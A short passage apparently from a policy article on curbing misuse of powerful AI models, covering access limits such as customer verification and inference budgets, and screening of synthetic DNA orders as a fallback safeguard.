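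**Limits on access.** A developer that hosts its strongest model can verify customers, limit their inference budgets and reserve some abilities for trusted users. Unlike the other remedies, this directly controls how much inference each person can buy. It doesn't require converting inference compute into an equivalent amount of training compute, but it does require the developer to keep the weights secure and stay ahead of models that anyone can download. AISI estimates that this lead is 4 to 7 months for cyber tasks.

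Because all of these measures can fail, Goemans and colleagues also recommend protecting what attackers need outside the computer. Their example is a requirement in the US government's AI Action Plan that federally funded researchers buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders. A supplier can refuse a dangerous order without knowing which model helped the customer or how long it ran.
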